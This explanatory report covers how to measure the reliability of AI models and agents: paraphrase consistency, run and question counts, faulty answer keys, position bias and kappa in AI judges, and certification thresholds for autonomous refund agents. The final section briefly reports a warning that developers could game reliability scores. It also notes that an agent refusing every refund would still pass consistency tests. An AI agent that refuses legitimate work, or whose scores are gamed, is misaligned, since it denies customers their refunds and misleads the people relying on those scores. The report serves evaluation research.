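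A score that requires every wording to be answered correctly needs more careful checking of the questions than an average does, because even a small share of bad rewordings can distort it. Suppose each question has five rewordings, and 5% of all rewordings change the right answer. Then 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, of questions contain at least one bad rewording, and a perfect model could score only 77%. Its average accuracy over the rewordings would still be 95%.

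A benchmark should also separate wrong answers from abstentions, or extra guessing may look like progress. Faghih and colleagues had seven models paraphrase SimpleQA questions before answering them, and accuracy rose for six. GPT-3.5's share of right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. With a one-point penalty for each error, five of the six models that had improved in accuracy score lower than before, while GPT-4o, the only model whose accuracy fell, scores higher.

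### How many runs and how many questions

Repeated runs are an expensive way to measure accuracy. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time overall, and differences between questions account for 0.10 of the total variance of 0.24, with variation between runs accounting for the rest. The standard error of its measured accuracy is

√((0.10 + 0.14/K) ÷ T),

where T is the number of questions and K the number of runs of each.

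| Questions | Runs of each | Total attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.2 points |

If a benchmark allows 500 attempts, using them on new questions improves the accuracy estimate more than repeating questions does, but running each question only once can't show whether a model is consistent. One compromise is to run every question once and repeat a random sample of them.

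If the score requires every run to succeed, the number of runs also has to be the same for every model. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 77% chance of passing five runs, a 60% chance of passing ten and a 36% chance of passing 20. Comparing five runs of one model with ten of another would therefore be of little use for judging either.

When two models answer the same questions, the uncertainty in the difference between their scores depends mainly on how often exactly one of them is right. Suppose this happens on 40 of 500 questions, with the first model right on 24 and the second on 16. The first leads by eight questions, or 1.6 percentage points. The standard error is about √40, or 6.3 questions, so the lead could easily be luck. Inconsistent models will differ on more questions by chance, so a benchmark needs more questions to separate them.

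### Wrong answer keys

An accuracy score measures agreement with the answer key, so it can't be more trustworthy than the key. Suppose the key to a 100-question test is wrong on ten questions because its author had a common misconception. A model that answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model with the same misconception scores 100. Repeating or rewording the test will produce the same false ranking.

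Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench because of faults that included wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Without those tasks, measured accuracy rose for all the agents, but consistency didn't reliably improve. Predictability improved more than any other part of reliability, mainly through better calibration.

The formula for outcome consistency explains much of this, because it gives the same score when successes and failures are swapped. An agent that solves a task in all five runs scores 1, and it still scores 1 if a wrong answer key makes it appear to fail all five times. If it solves the task in four of the five runs, a wrong key may change the result to one success and four failures, but the score is 0.36 either way. A good consistency score is therefore no evidence that the key is right. A wrong key does affect calibration,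 because a confident right answer is counted as a confident mistake.

Agreement between models can, however, help find the faulty questions. If several strong models keep giving the same answer and that answer differs from the key, an expert should look at that question first. The models may share a mistake, as GPT-5.5 and Claude seem to have done on some of the Vanguard questions, so the expert has to decide from outside evidence instead of adopting the majority answer.

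### Judges that repeat their verdicts

Benchmarks with open-ended answers often use an AI model as the judge, so the score also depends on the judge's accuracy and consistency. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 such judges from nine providers on three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 judgments.

Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time when a test was repeated, but strongly favoured responses in one position. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of responses in both orders, so a fair judge should pick the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 points, so it chose one position about 69% of the time. Unless ties affect the figure, it must have picked the same position in both orders, and so preferred a different response each time, on at least 38% of the pairs. Repeating the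 test in a single order would not have revealed these contradictions.

Norman and colleagues also argue that the usual measure of a judge's accuracy, the share of verdicts that match a human's, is too generous because some matches happen by chance. They prefer Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 for a judge that does no better than chance and 1 for one that always agrees. On MT-Bench, where people compared pairs of chatbot replies, the best judge matched the human verdict 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. For all 21 judges, kappa was 34 to 41 points below the raw figure.

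Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If a judge and a human each preferred the first reply half the time, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The raw figure leaves out pairs that the human called a tie, and kappa seems to include them, so part of the gap may arise because judges are bad at recognising ties. On RewardBench, where one reply in each pair is better, the gap averaged only about 10 points.

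A judge that does well on one benchmark may do badly on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which measures human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct response. The MT-Bench ranking means little on its own because the 21 judges' kappas fall within a narrow range, from 0.38 to 0.51, compared with 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench.

Judges also struggle with questions they can't answer themselves, as Krumdick and colleagues found. Their study used 160 questions written by finance professionals and expert verdicts on 1,200 model responses, according to Zhang and colleagues. Supplying a reference answer should help, but like any answer key, it may be wrong.

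A legal exam gives another reason for caution about AI judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes how models sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An AI judge's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber. The study covered one exam and a few models, and newer judges may do better.

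A benchmark that relies on an AI judge should report how well the judge agrees with experts on that benchmark, how often it gives the same verdict when asked again, and how often its verdict changes when the responses swap places.

### What official texts ask for

Official texts mention both properties. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy and consistent performance in high-risk AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, lists "valid and reliable" as a characteristic of trustworthy AI, a pairing also common in psychological testing.

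The NIST framework organises an institution's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, regard it as guidance and say that a claim of reliability still needs measured results for the exact system in use. If a company changes the prompt, the model or a tool, it should record the change and retest whatever the change affects. A benchmark result would then apply only to the configuration tested, so the refund agent's score would no longer be valid after an update to its instructions.

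Pan and colleagues also want evaluators to count a correct answer that follows invalid reasoning as a failure, and a justified decision to hand the case to a person as a success. Both rules make sense for an agent that acts on its reasoning, but they make the answer key much harder to write because someone has to judge the steps as well as the result. A model's written reasoning also may not show how it reached its answer.

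### Disclosing the errors that agreement hides

Zhang and colleagues propose that anyone who filters answers by agreement should publish three figures. The values below come from their finance data, where answers with a consistency of at least 0.8 passed the filter.

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Error rate among the answers that pass | 5.8% |
| Share of all errors that pass | 60% |
| Share of the errors that pass in which every wording got the identical wrong answer | 77.7% |

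The first is the most useful for deciding whether to trust the filter. The second needs to be reported with the overall error rate, because it can get worse as a model improves. If a model makes 60 consistent errors and 40 random ones, and its developer eliminates the random ones, the share of errors that pass the filter rises from 60% to 100% without any new errors. The third depends on how the evaluator compares answers, as the difference between multiple-choice and numerical questions in the same data showed.

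All three figures require known answers, and people often adopt agreement filters to avoid needing them. A sample of 200 labelled answers is enough for a rough estimate of the first figure. But at the study's overall error rate of 8.7%, the sample would contain only about 17 errors, and the estimate of the second figure could be off by more than 20 percentage points. Getting within ten points would take about 1,100 labelled answers. Zhang and colleagues also want separate figures for each way of varying the question, which would multiply the number of labelled answers needed.

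### Demanding more reliability from autonomous agents

Rabanser and colleagues propose requiring more reliability from agents as their autonomy increases. A company could let an agent draft refund decisions for an employee at one level of consistency and safety, but require a higher level before letting it issue refunds alone. They compare this to the certification aircraft systems need before entering service.

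The proposal puts the burden of proof where mistakes are hardest to catch, but the tests require many attempts. The Princeton protocol runs each task five times and adds five paraphrases, then further attempts with tool failures and altered data formats, for a total of at least 12 attempts per task. A plain accuracy score needs one. High thresholds require far more. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts without a failure. For 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000, and might have to start again after each update to the agent.

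Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers could game the scores, and that companies could use a good score to justify releasing an agent too early. Consistency thresholds are especially easy for an inaccurate agent to meet, since one that refuses every refund would pass. A company would also have to set a minimum accuracy and test the agent on cases whose right answers the company already knows.
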